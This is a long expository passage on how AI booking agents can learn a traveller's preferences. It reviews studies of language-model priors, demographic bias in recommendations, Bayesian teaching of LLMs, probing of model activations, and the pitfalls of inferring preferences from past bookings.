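A prior needs a spread as well as an average, and the language model was much worse at supplying the spread. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range around each answer, the ranges were so narrow that the program barely learned. They had to make the ranges about 16 times wider before the program learned as fast as it did with the fixed width. Asking the same question eight times and using the spread of the answers also gave too narrow a prior, because a model can give nearly the same answer each time and still be wrong about the user.

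In the earlier example, if the standard deviation of w were $2.50 instead of $40, four bookings averaging $140 would move the estimate only from $60 to $60.31. The agent would need 1,024 bookings to give the user's own record half the weight.

Language models also often give probabilities that don't add up to 1. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), researchers asked models for the probability that a person with a given demographic profile would choose each option on a list, such as 300 restaurants. Of 180 answers checked from nine models, only 40 per cent had probabilities that added up to between 0.95 and 1.05. A program can rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, but any errors in their proportions remain.

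Unlike a fixed width, survey data also show which preferences go together. If people who dislike stops also tend to dislike early departures, one booking tells the agent about both. Arcanjo and colleagues tested how much this helps by keeping the language model's averages and taking the pattern of variation from the hierarchical model. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points at cold start, but after eleven choices between credit cards it was 77.5 per cent instead of 70.9, close to that of the full hierarchical model.

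### Facts about the user

Giving the language model facts about the user raised its cold-start accuracy on three of the seven datasets and lowered it on four. The gains were all statistically significant: 15.1 points for London trips, 7.6 for beer and 6.7 for Swissmetro. The drops were smaller, and only the one for credit cards, 3.2 points, was significant. The other three, all for cars, could be due to chance.

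The hierarchical models' results suggest a reason for the difference. These models had the same facts and could measure from data how much each one mattered. The facts raised their accuracy by 7 to 8 points for London trips and beer and by about 2 for Swissmetro, but changed it by less than half a point on the four datasets where the language model did worse. On those four, the facts had little predictive value, but the language model still changed its estimates in response to them.

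The credit card profiles contained only age, gender and income. The London trip profiles included whether the person had a driving licence, a car in the household or a pass for free public transport. The beer profiles included how often the person bought beer and at what price. These travel and beer facts are much more closely related to the choice. But such facts do not always help, since the car buyers' profiles included daily mileage and access to charging. The study also did not test the facts one at a time.

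The air travel survey had a similar result for the preference in the running example. Women and people travelling in groups were less sensitive to fares, and travellers who checked bags minded connections less. Warburg and colleagues found that including such facts made the model fit the choices significantly better. It also reduced the unexplained variation in what people would pay for most features of a flight, but they found no reduction in the variation in what people would pay to avoid a connection. An agent that knew the Boston traveller's gender, income and luggage would still have a wide range of possible values for w.

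A hierarchical model estimates the effect of gender from recorded choices, while a language model learns it from training text, which contains stereotypes as well as real differences. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) asked a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to pick 20 films from a list of 500. Action films made up 35 per cent of its picks when it had no information about the user, 40.5 per cent for "a boy" and 14.8 per cent for "a girl". In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) found significant differences by race and gender in the products that models suggested.

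Such differences don't by themselves show that the recommendations were worse. Andre and colleagues counted any departure from the list for a neutral user as bias, and did not check either list against what real girls watch. They themselves ask whether recommending Italian films to an Italian speaker is personalization or bias. Leaving out the user's nationality also amounts to a guess about it, since a larger version of the model picked 91 per cent Western films when it had no facts about the user.

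Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and had them predict each person's answers to 55 questions. The profiles improved the average correlation with the real answers for five of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, for which it rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 81 per cent of people, GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's real answers were. When the researchers made the same comparison between people and other members of their group, the figure was about 50 per cent.

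Some of this pull is reasonable. If an agent knows only someone's group, the group average is its best guess, and a hierarchical model would make the same guess. The pull in Qwen2.5-7B is harder to justify, because the profiles drew its predictions towards the group for 69 per cent of people and made them less accurate, with the correlation falling from 0.599 to 0.550. When a conversation replaced the profile, the pull weakened for every model, and with GPT-5.1 it affected only 32 per cent of people. However, GPT-5.1's predictions were then slightly less accurate than with no information about the person.

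A booking agent can start with a guess based on group membership, but it matters how long that guess lasts. Suppose older travellers have an average w of $80 and younger ones $50, with a standard deviation of $40 within each group and the same noise as before. The agent starts with estimates $30 apart for two people who differ only in age. If they make identical bookings, the gap shrinks to $15 after four bookings and $7.50 after twelve. If the agent instead assumed a standard deviation of $2.50 within each group, the gap would still be $29.88 after four. An overconfident prior therefore makes the agent keep treating people differently because of their age despite identical bookings, even if the group averages are correct.

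Direct evidence of taste weakened the stereotypes in the film test too. When Andre and colleagues told a larger Gemma model that the user was a fan of action films, its lists for different groups became more alike, with an especially large change for "a girl". But the models in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) inferred gender from stereotyped topics of conversation, and sometimes kept that inference even after the user stated a different gender. Removing age and gender from an agent's prompt may therefore not stop it from using them, since a name or a past conversation can suggest both.

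The size of the effect depends on how the model learns who the user is. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of cue, including names, explicit statements and earlier conversations, across seven models and more than ten million responses. Explicit statements produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues did. Tests that describe the user as "a girl" may therefore overstate the effect in ordinary use, where people seldom introduce themselves that way. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that take spoken input, explicitly stating the speaker's demographics improved personalization when users had asked for it but increased stereotyped answers when they had not.

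Group data help with some choices, as the London and beer results show. But where researchers have compared demographic facts with even a short record of a person's choices, the record has usually been much more useful. Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996), in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, estimated how much a seller would gain by tailoring coupons to each household. Compared with giving every household the same coupon, knowing a single past purchase raised net revenue from coupons by 50 per cent, and knowing a fairly short purchase history raised it to two and a half times as much.

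Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021) revisited the question in *Optimal Price Targeting*, using supermarket data on mayonnaise and more flexible methods. Purchase histories again improved profits greatly and demographics only slightly. Several machine-learning models that used demographics alone did worse than a uniform coupon. Hierarchical Bayes models raised profits by 13 to 16.7 per cent over the uniform coupon, whichever data they used. The seller's interests may differ from the shopper's, but these gains depend on knowing how each person responds to price, which a booking agent also needs to know. The study also found almost no correlation between how accurately a model predicted purchases and how much profit it made, so the accuracy figures for Agentic-Priors may be a poor guide to the quality of its bookings.

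In *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), a language model that predicted customers' choices showed the same pattern. It matched 42.8 per cent of the choices with no information about the customer, 42.4 per cent with a basic profile, and 51.6 per cent with a summary of four earlier choices.

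## How language models update on a user's choices

A prior matters less with each booking, as long as the agent revises it correctly. A Bayesian program does this by multiplying probabilities. A language model with the user's bookings in its prompt has no such procedure built in, because it produces its recommendation by predicting the next words of a text. Arcanjo and colleagues found that learning from a prompt in this way can be much less accurate than Bayes' rule, and a simpler task helps to show where it goes wrong.

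### The flight recommendation task

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) simplified the flight game of Lin and colleagues by leaving out the conversation about preferences. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one to the same simulated user, who then reveals which they prefer. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without giving it the answers. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

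Each user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four features, and always chooses the flight with the highest weighted score. A user with a weight of −1 on price strongly prefers cheap flights, and one with a weight of 1 strongly prefers expensive ones. There are 625 possible combinations of weights, which give 624 users after excluding the one with all weights at zero. Prices run from about $100 to $1,000, so a user with weights of −1 on price and −0.5 on stops would pay $225 to avoid a stop.

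The benchmark is a program that starts by treating all 624 sets of weights as equally likely. After each choice, it discards every set that would have scored another flight above the chosen one. It then averages the remaining sets and recommends the flight that scores highest under that average. This is Bayes' rule without choice noise, which is correct here because the simulated users always choose the flight that scores highest under their own weights.

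| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

Even the exact program was wrong about one time in five after seeing the user's five choices, because five choices are seldom enough to determine all four weights. Its accuracy was almost perfect when the researchers picked sets of flights that revealed as much as possible about the user. Gemma 2 9B was no more accurate with those sets than with uninformative ones.

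The people in the table were 720 online participants who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. They improved by 8 points, but many relied on simple rules such as always picking the cheapest flight. The smaller language models hardly improved. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy was still 37 per cent after 30 rounds, so slow learning alone doesn't explain its result. Its accuracy was 39 per cent when asked to reason step by step and 36 per cent when given plain numbers instead of flight descriptions.

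In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the work for Google Research, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. Gemini 1.5 Pro described a typical user as preferring cheap, short and early flights before it had seen any choices. This is a sensible prior for real travellers, but in the task as many users want expensive flights as cheap ones. Gemma 2 9B did worse the further a user's preferences were from its initial assumptions. The task therefore measures how well a model can abandon its prior, which it would seldom need to do for real travellers with ordinary tastes.

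### Knowing the preference and choosing the flight

To recommend a flight, the assistant has to estimate what the user wants and then work out which flight fits that estimate best. To separate these steps, Qiu and colleagues asked each model questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. A separate program turned these probabilities into average weights and picked the flight with the highest score.

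| Model | Model picks the flight | Program picks from the model's stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% |

Four of these five models had inferred more about the user than their recommendations showed. Another test points to the same difficulty in using information about the user. The researchers put the exact program's probabilities into Gemma's prompt, in words, so that it only had to apply them, and Gemma chose correctly 38 per cent of the time. When Gemma restated the user's preferences and the program chose, accuracy was 62 per cent.

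A booking agent can divide the work this way. The language model would read the history and write an estimate of how much the traveller cares about price, stops and departure time, and ordinary code would use that estimate to score the flights. The traveller could also read the estimate and correct it. But the code can score only the features its designers have listed, so it would ignore a wish such as avoiding the airport where the traveller once lost a suitcase.

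### Bayesian teaching

The alternative is to train the model to do both steps itself. Qiu and colleagues did this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. Their method, Bayesian teaching, has four steps:

1. The exact Bayesian program plays the assistant for each of the 624 simulated users, ten times over, for five rounds each time.
2. The program often recommends the wrong flight, especially in early rounds. The user corrects it, and it updates its probabilities before the next recommendation.
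3. The researchers write out the 6,240 interactions as conversations. These contain the flights, the recommendations and the user's replies, but none of the program's probabilities.
4. The language model learns to predict the assistant's words from everything that came before them in the conversation.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B was right 76 per cent of the time when trained with Bayesian teaching and 61 per cent when trained on correct answers. The figures were 75 and 62 for Llama 3 8B, and 68 and 53 for Qwen 2.5 7B. After training, all three models improved from round to round. Training took about an hour per model.

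A model learns more from an assistant that makes mistakes. The example of the Boston traveller suggests why. After his first booking, there is about a two-thirds chance that his w is $150, so if the next direct flight costs $100 more than the one-stop, the Bayesian program recommends the direct flight. But if his true w is $50, the correct answer is the one-stop.

Training data built from correct answers would include many travellers with this visible history. The answer would be the direct flight for about two thirds of them and the one-stop for the rest, and nothing in the conversation would explain the difference. In the Bayesian data, the same history always leads to the direct flight, so the model can learn how the evidence should affect the recommendation. This may not be the whole explanation, because a large enough set of correct answers should average out such differences, yet Qiu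 and colleagues saw no significant gain from adding examples.

The researchers ruled out two other explanations for why Gemma did better when trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations than on correct answers. The first was that any mistakes in the training data help, perhaps by keeping the model from memorising answers. They replaced 40 per cent of the recommendations in the correct-answer conversations with random wrong ones, roughly matching the Bayesian program's error rate over the five rounds. Gemma trained on these reached only 45 per cent accuracy. The second was that the Bayesian program had an unfair advantage because its prior exactly matched the simulated users. Accuracy was 71 per cent when the program started from Gemma's own biased prior and 66 per cent when it started from the opposite prior. Both are below the 76 per cent reached with the matching prior but above the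 61 per cent from correct answers.

Another option is to train the model to state its beliefs. When Gemma learned only to report the exact program's best estimate of the user's weights, its own picks were right 55 per cent of the time, while a program using its stated beliefs was right 79 per cent of the time. When it learned both the estimates and the recommendations, the two figures were 78 and 79 per cent, close to the exact program's 81. After ordinary Bayesian teaching, Gemma's own picks were right 76 per cent of the time, and those based on its stated beliefs 72 per cent. The separate program is therefore most useful with a model that has had no such training. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) applies a similar idea to tasks in which the assistant must also choose its questions. It trains Llama 3.1 8B on a Bayesian teacher's actions, with or without a written record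 of the teacher's beliefs.

### From flights to hotels and shopping

The flight tests used new flights but the same 624 sets of weights as the training data. A different kind of choice is a better test of whether the models had learned a general skill. In the hotel task, the features were distance to downtown, price, rating and amenities. In the shopping task, the assistant chose among real products with written descriptions, for a user with hidden goals such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The table gives final accuracy for Gemma 2 9B, which had trained only on flights.

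| Task | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Bayesian teaching | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81%, exact program |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81%, exact program |
| Shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84%, Gemma trained on shopping |

The other two models followed the same pattern, though for Qwen in the shopping task the difference between the two kinds of training could be due to chance. The shopping result is the most relevant to a booking agent, because nobody can write an exact Bayesian program for thousands of products whose differences appear only in their descriptions, and real flights have some of the same variety in their fare rules, cabin layouts and airports. But training on the shopping task itself still worked 11 points better, so a company with suitable records of its own would do well to use them.

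The shopping users still had fixed goals and always preferred the product that best matched those goals. The assistant also saw every option they rejected. A real booking history may contain only the ticket the traveller bought, and none of these experiments shows how well a trained model would infer preferences from such a record.

### When the users are real people

Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to play the user, to see what happens when users are not perfectly consistent. Each person rated their own preferences for the four features, then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The instructions were to choose in line with their ratings and to think for at least 30 seconds. Even so, they picked the flight that scored highest under their ratings only 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they were inattentive or because the ratings left out something that mattered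 to them.

The untrained models did well with these users from the start, but did not improve as they saw more choices. Most people prefer cheaper flights, so the models' prior was good enough. The researchers checked this explanation by keeping only the simulated users whose weights matched real people's ratings. Untrained Gemma's accuracy was about 60 per cent for this group, compared with 37 per cent for all 624 simulated users. An agent could therefore satisfy many customers on their first bookings without learning anything about them, and a test on typical customers would not reveal that it fails to learn.

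The trained models and the exact program improved over the rounds, but all were less accurate with people than with simulated users. Bayesian teaching again worked better than training on correct answers. Bayesian-taught Gemma's lead over the untrained version was larger for the two fifths of people who chose in line with their ratings in at least four of the five rounds. The researchers also tested the assistants on 100 new sets of flights, using the person's ratings to determine the correct answers. Untrained Gemma began with the best accuracy but got worse as it saw more of the person's choices, while Bayesian-taught Gemma ended up ahead.

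The trained models also did better with real people than the exact program used to train them. That program doesn't allow for mistakes, so a single mistaken choice can make it permanently rule out the user's true weights. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this by replacing some of simulated users' choices with random ones. One random choice lowered the program's accuracy in the fifth round from 81 to 68 per cent, and three lowered it to 42. When Qiu and colleagues made simulated users choose against their preferences 10 to 60 per cent of the time, Bayesian-taught Gemma was more accurate than the program.

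This result compares language models only with a program whose likelihood was wrong for these users, though Qiu and colleagues take it as evidence that language models cope with noise better than symbolic programs do. For real bookings, a fairer benchmark is a program with the logit likelihood, which allows for slips.

### Inside the trained models

A model can give the same recommendations as a Bayesian program without working the same way. It might have learned shortcuts that succeed on flights like those in the tests but fail elsewhere. Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma 2 9B, and set four requirements for calling a model a Bayesian decision maker.

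| Requirement | Trained on correct answers | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Its recommendations follow Bayes' rule | Met | Met |
| It represents the right probabilities internally | Met | Met |
| Its recommendations depend on those probabilities | Not met | Partly met |
| It turns them into a choice by expected utility | Not met | Partly met |

The Bayesian-taught model made the same recommendation as the exact program 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained on correct answers. These figures measure agreement with the program, which may be wrong about the user. Both models met the first requirement because they also responded to changes in the evidence in line with Bayes' rule. Changing the order of the user's choices made no significant difference to either model, but making three of the choices random lowered agreement for both.

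For the second requirement, the researchers used probes. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula fitted to predict some quantity from these numbers, in this case the exact program's probabilities for the user's weights. From about the middle of Gemma's 42 layers, the probe could predict these probabilities in both trained models, though more accurately in the Bayesian-taught one. It recovered hardly anything from the untrained model, so the information must have come from the training.

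A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. So the researchers changed the activations and checked whether the recommendation changed. For each feature, they took the 500 conversations in which the exact program's estimates most strongly indicated that the user wanted, for example, a low price, and averaged the model's activations across them. They then blended this average into the model's activations in other conversations to simulate the same inference about those users. If the exact program's estimates were changed in the same way, its recommendation would change in about a third of these cases.

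The score is the average of two success rates, one for when the recommendation should change and one for when it should stay the same. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 50 per cent. The Bayesian-taught model scored 77 per cent, and the model trained on correct answers scored 52 per cent. Adding random numbers of the same overall size had almost no effect, so the changes in recommendation came from the belief about the user.

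Tsvilodub and colleagues also swapped these beliefs between the two models. The swap raised the score of the model trained on correct answers from 52 to 61 per cent and lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score from 77 to 61 per cent. Bayesian teaching had therefore given Gemma better beliefs, but the model trained on correct answers still used those beliefs poorly.

To measure how much each model lost in moving from belief to choice, the researchers gave the probabilities found by the probe to a program that picked the flight with the highest expected utility. This raised the Bayesian-taught model's agreement with the exact program only from 84 to 86 per cent, so most of its remaining error comes from its beliefs. The other model's agreement rose from 69 to 78 per cent. The untrained models in the earlier test also made worse choices than a program could make from their beliefs.

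The evidence for these findings is strongest for Gemma. Changing the beliefs also worked in Llama 3.1 8B but had almost no effect in Qwen 2.5 7B, although Bayesian teaching had greatly improved Qwen's recommendations. Qwen was also the model whose stated beliefs remained useless after training, and a program that relied on them was right only 36 per cent of the time. So a model can learn to recommend well while still describing the user's preferences wrongly, and a traveller who checked that description would be misled about how the agent was choosing.

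An agent also needs a reliable estimate of how likely its recommendation is to be wrong. The Bayesian-taught model gave the flight it chose an average probability of 74 per cent, and Qiu and colleagues had measured its accuracy at 76 per cent. The model trained on correct answers gave an average of 72 per cent, but its measured accuracy was 61 per cent, so on this rough comparison only that model was overconfident. A correct average doesn't establish calibration, because the model must also assign lower probabilities when the evidence is weak. The Bayesian-taught model's uncertainty correlated with that of the exact program at 0.61, against 0.30 for the other model. Both models were wrong more often when the exact program's uncertainty was high, which is when an agent should consider asking the user.

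### What current models learn from choices

The models in the flight task date from 2024 and early 2025, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether newer models that reason before answering would need such training. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this question with experiments on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In these experiments, a simulated customer has $100 to spend on two assets, A and B. Only one asset will pay out, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. Spending everything on the cheaper asset gives the highest average return, but buying some of both is safer.

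Two numbers describe each customer. One is ordinary risk aversion, which makes extra money worth less the more the customer already has. The other, β, is disappointment aversion, which puts extra weight on the worse of the two outcomes. The customer's utility is

U = [1/(2 + β)] × u(better outcome) + [1 − 1/(2 + β)] × u(worse outcome)

where u is the value of an amount of money, given the customer's risk aversion. With β at 0, the two outcomes have equal weight. With β at 0.9, the better outcome has a weight of 34 per cent and the worse one 66. A negative β gives more weight to the better outcome.

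Each language model was given 1, 5, 25 or 125 of a customer's past choices, with the prices, but not the formula. It then recommended how to spend $100 at each of 25 new pairs of prices. For a customer with typical values, five choices were enough for GPT-5's recommendations to come within 5 per cent of the ideal amounts on average, but 125 choices brought them no closer.

The researchers fitted the formula to GPT-5's recommendations to find the preferences those recommendations implied. As the history grew, the implied risk aversion moved towards the typical customer's true value, but the implied disappointment aversion stayed near zero, the value in standard economic theory. With more data, Gemini's recommendations improved mainly for customers with strong disappointment aversion and got worse for many others. Claude's recommendations improved for most kinds of customer, and Claude recovered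 both risk aversion and disappointment aversion.

Three standard machine-learning methods improved for every kind of customer, which shows that the data contained usable evidence that GPT-5 didn't use. With support vector regression, a method for fitting curves to data, the utility lost through poor recommendations fell by more than 95 per cent for most customers between five choices and 125. These comparisons measure each method's improvement from its own starting point, so they don't rank the methods by final accuracy.

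One possible reason is that GPT-5's hypotheses never included the right kind of preference. A model that distinguishes customers only by how cautious they are may not account for disappointment, just as the Boston agent's list did not include a w of $100. Similarly, an agent might learn a traveller's average willingness to pay for a direct flight but miss that it triples when the alternative is the last connection of the day.

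GPT-5 also made a simpler mistake when it had only one choice to learn from. In one case, asset A cost $1.94 and asset B $6.77, and the customer bought 51 units of A and almost none of B. GPT-5 then recommended putting nearly everything into A, even at prices where A was much more expensive than B. It treated the customer's response to price as a preference for A. A booking agent would make the same mistake if it always paid extra for direct flights because a traveller once took one that happened to be cheaper.

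The language models in this experiment had cleaner and longer histories than a booking agent would have, because the simulated customers were perfectly consistent and few travellers have 125 bookings on record. The models' failure to use the extra data therefore matters mainly for frequent flyers, but their mistake with a single choice could affect any new user.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, used shorter histories from real people. Their 267 participants each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They then made 13 similar choices. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74 per cent of these later choices when given the earlier ones, and 71 per cent when given the written instructions. Random guessing would get 50 per cent right. Results with GPT-5.4 were similar.

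Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions, and the other eleven added only about 3 points. This resembles the early plateau in the flight task. Claude may have failed to learn more, or people's choices may have been too inconsistent for anyone to predict much better. Some pairs also had an answer that most people would pick, which Claude could predict without knowing the person. The experiment had no exact program as a benchmark, so it cannot separate these effects.

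The written instructions did worse largely because people found their preferences hard to put into words. When an AI wrote the instructions, they predicted choices about as well as past choices did. Past choices worked better for about half the participants and written instructions for a quarter, with no difference for the rest. Participants could not reliably tell which method worked better for them, since the share who picked correctly was not significantly above 50 per cent. An agent with both kinds of evidence should therefore be cautious about letting the user decide which to rely on.

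Current reasoning models can calculate Bayesian updates correctly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models in an invented world of proteins, where an agent runs experiments to identify a protein's class. The researchers set all the probabilities, so they could compute the exact posterior. Models that answered without reasoning violated Bayes' rule, but modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. Filbry and colleagues suggest that such models may no longer need a separate system to update their beliefs.

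This removes one of the obstacles for a booking agent. The protein world has a fixed list of classes and known rules for the probability of each result, but a traveller's history has neither, so the agent must decide which preferences are possible and how often people choose against them. If it assumes that travellers never choose against their preferences, it can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still be as overconfident as the Boston agent with s at $10.

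Long histories are another difficulty, as a traveller's choices may build up over many conversations. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived turn by turn. Larger models updated better and occasionally matched the exact posterior. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which studied games with hidden information, found that updating got worse over long interactions. In the early rounds, beliefs read from the models' activations also followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the models' stated beliefs. An agent can avoid relying on the model's running estimate by storing each choice with its alternatives and having code recompute the probabilities whenever a new request arrives.

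## What past bookings cannot show

Code that recomputes the probabilities from a stored history can still get w wrong. The calculation assumes that the traveller chose each flight themselves, from options the agent knows about, and for reasons included in the utility function. The agent can't check any of these assumptions from an airline receipt.

### Whose choice it was

The Boston traveller paid $80 extra for a direct flight on his first trip and refused to pay $120 extra on his second. From these two bookings, the agent calculated a 41 per cent probability that his w is $150. If his employer had required a direct flight on the first trip, he would have flown direct whatever his w was. The likelihood of that booking would then be 1 for every candidate value, so the booking would not change the agent's probabilities.

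| w | He chose both flights | His employer dictated the first |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% | 45% |
| $50 | 41% | 40% |
| $150 | 41% | 15% |

His average w falls from $83 to $43. If the next direct flight costs $60 more than the one-stop, an agent that knows about the employer's rule buys the one-stop, while an agent that doesn't buys the direct flight.

Often the agent can only suspect such a rule. It can then use a mixed likelihood:

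P(direct | w) = q + (1 − q) × (logit probability)

where q is the probability that the employer required a direct flight. With q at one half, the probabilities after both bookings are 38, 40 and 21 per cent. A company card on the booking would be a reason to raise q. Even an employer that leaves the choice to him usually pays the $80, so the booking shows little about what he would pay himself. Companions cause similar trouble, because he may have flown direct for the sake of a friend who hates connections.

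The agent can also mistake its own purchases for the traveller's choices. After his first booking, its average for w is $111, so it would buy him the next two direct flights at $80 extra. If it records them as his choices, the probability that w is $150 rises from 66 to 95 per cent, although he has chosen only once. Each purchase recorded this way makes the next one more likely, and the history starts to look like a consistent habit.

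If he approved the purchases, they are some evidence, but weaker evidence than bookings he made himself. Suppose he saw both fares and would have paid $30 to avoid the trouble of changing the agent's pick. Starting from equal priors, one approval of the direct flight raises the probability of $150 to 56 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for his own booking. If the agent showed him only the flight it had picked, his approval is even weaker evidence, because he may not have known that a cheaper one existed.

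To correct for this, the agent should record who decided, who paid and who travelled for each booking, and use that record when estimating how likely the booking would be under a given set of preferences. Purchases the traveller never reviewed should not count as evidence of his preferences, but a later complaint or cancellation should, because he made it himself.

### What else was on offer

A one-stop booking is no evidence about w if there was no direct flight. An agent that wrongly assumes he turned down a direct flight for $80 more would cut the probability that w is $150 from 33 to 9 per cent.

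*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error. It opens with a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one he notices. A robot that assumes he also considered the cheaper, larger pack beside it concludes that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They tested the effect with simulated people who chose routes across a grid containing lava. The robot saw each person's best available route and inferred how much the person minded lava and long journeys. It was wrong about which routes were available in various ways, and each kind of error was tested in 24 cases. Regret is the reward the robot lost by learning from the wrong set of routes instead of the right one, so a negative figure means the error happened to help.

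| Options the robot assumed | Could the person take the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some real ones missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some false ones added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some false ones added | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, since a slightly wrong belief often leads to the same route. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst nearly 25. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst of all the options the robot considers, which leads it to infer the opposite of what the person prefers.

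The same error could happen when a traveller books late at night and the only flights left are a one-stop at $260 and a two-stop at $250. He takes the one-stop. The next morning, the agent looks up the route and finds his flight listed with newly released direct flights at $220 and $240, so he seems to have paid more to make a stop.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the worst case less likely. The advice needs care with flights, since the agent in the first example went wrong by assuming a direct flight that never existed. Freedman and colleagues also propose that the robot check its assumed options with the person when a choice looks unrealistic.

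A traveller may not have seen every flight that was available. In *Deep Choice Model Using Pointer Networks for Airline Itinerary Prediction*, Mottini and Acuna-Agost (2018) note that most flight sites show about 15 results per page and that users look at the first page most closely. If a direct flight was on page three, the traveller may have booked a connecting flight without seeing it, so the booking doesn't show that they rejected the direct one.

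Price changes make it hard to reconstruct a user's options later. *DCRNet* (Huang, Zhuangzhuoran and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese travel platform Fliggy, reports that about 80 per cent of air tickets go through as many as ten price changes within an hour. Users there often respond by watching a fare for a while before they buy, so waiting is also one of their options.

A list of bookings also leaves out the times a user chose not to buy. In the Expedia hotel data used in *Calibrating an Imperfect Auxiliary Predictor for Unobserved No-Purchase Choice* (2026), about 30 per cent of search sessions ended without a booking. If the Boston traveller takes the train because every direct flight costs $200 extra, his choice reveals something about w that an agent reading only his flight bookings will miss.

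An agent can avoid most of these errors by saving the search results when the traveller chooses, with their prices and order, and recording how far he scrolled. For older bookings, it may have only the ticket. It can then estimate the probability that a direct flight was available, as it did for the employer's rule, or ignore the booking when estimating w.

### Features the agent leaves out

The logit's random term is meant to account for whatever the utility function omits. This works if the omitted reasons are unrelated to the features the agent tracks. Suppose the traveller collects miles with the only airline that flies direct from Boston to the city he visits most. The miles are worth $60 to him on each trip, and his true w is $50. He will tend to take the direct flight whenever it costs less than $110 extra, and an agent that doesn't know about the miles will conclude that w is $110.

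More bookings on that route make the agent more certain of its wrong estimate. If another airline offers a direct flight on a different route for $90 extra, the agent buys it, and the traveller pays $90 for something worth $50 to him.

The agent would learn more from one booking where the two reasons favour different flights than from ten more where they favour the same one. It can look for such bookings in the history, and treat a run of surprising refusals on one airline or route as a sign that its model of the traveller is missing a feature. The traveller can also tell the agent the reason.

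Even large industry datasets have such gaps. Amadeus, which runs a booking network connecting airlines and travel agencies, has a dataset of flight choices with 15 features, including price, duration, connections, airline and departure time. *Mix It Up* (Avranas, Maaroufi and colleagues, 2025) lists all 15, and none describes baggage allowances, refund terms or loyalty scheme membership.

### The purpose of the trip

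The Boston traveller's two bookings looked inconsistent because no candidate value of w explained both. But if he flew first for work, at his own expense, and then on holiday, he may have a different w for each kind of trip. Taken separately, the bookings give an average w of $111 for work and $43 for holidays, so the combined estimate of $83 is too low for his work trips and too high for his holidays.

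The scope of a preference learned from past behaviour is the set of situations in which it applies. An agent can split the booking history by type of trip to find that scope, but each part then contains less evidence. If it sorts twelve bookings by work or leisure, alone or accompanied, and short or long stay, it has eight groups with an average of one and a half bookings each.

A compromise is to use all the bookings but give more weight to those that resemble the current trip. The ranking system that Huang and colleagues built for Fliggy weights each of the user's past searches by how similar it and its circumstances are to the current one. It also keeps a separate summary of the dissimilar trips, since some tastes carry over. Its accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that it ranks a flight the user wanted above one the user didn't. Removing the component that does both lowered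 the AUC only from 0.788 to 0.781. The drop may be small partly because other parts of the system still used the history. A similar search is also only a rough sign of a similar purpose.

### Noise and hidden reasons

Even if the agent knew who chose every flight, from which options and for what kind of trip, it could estimate only the product of a person's weights and the noise parameter in a logit model, not each separately, as Bierlaire's derivation of the model shows.

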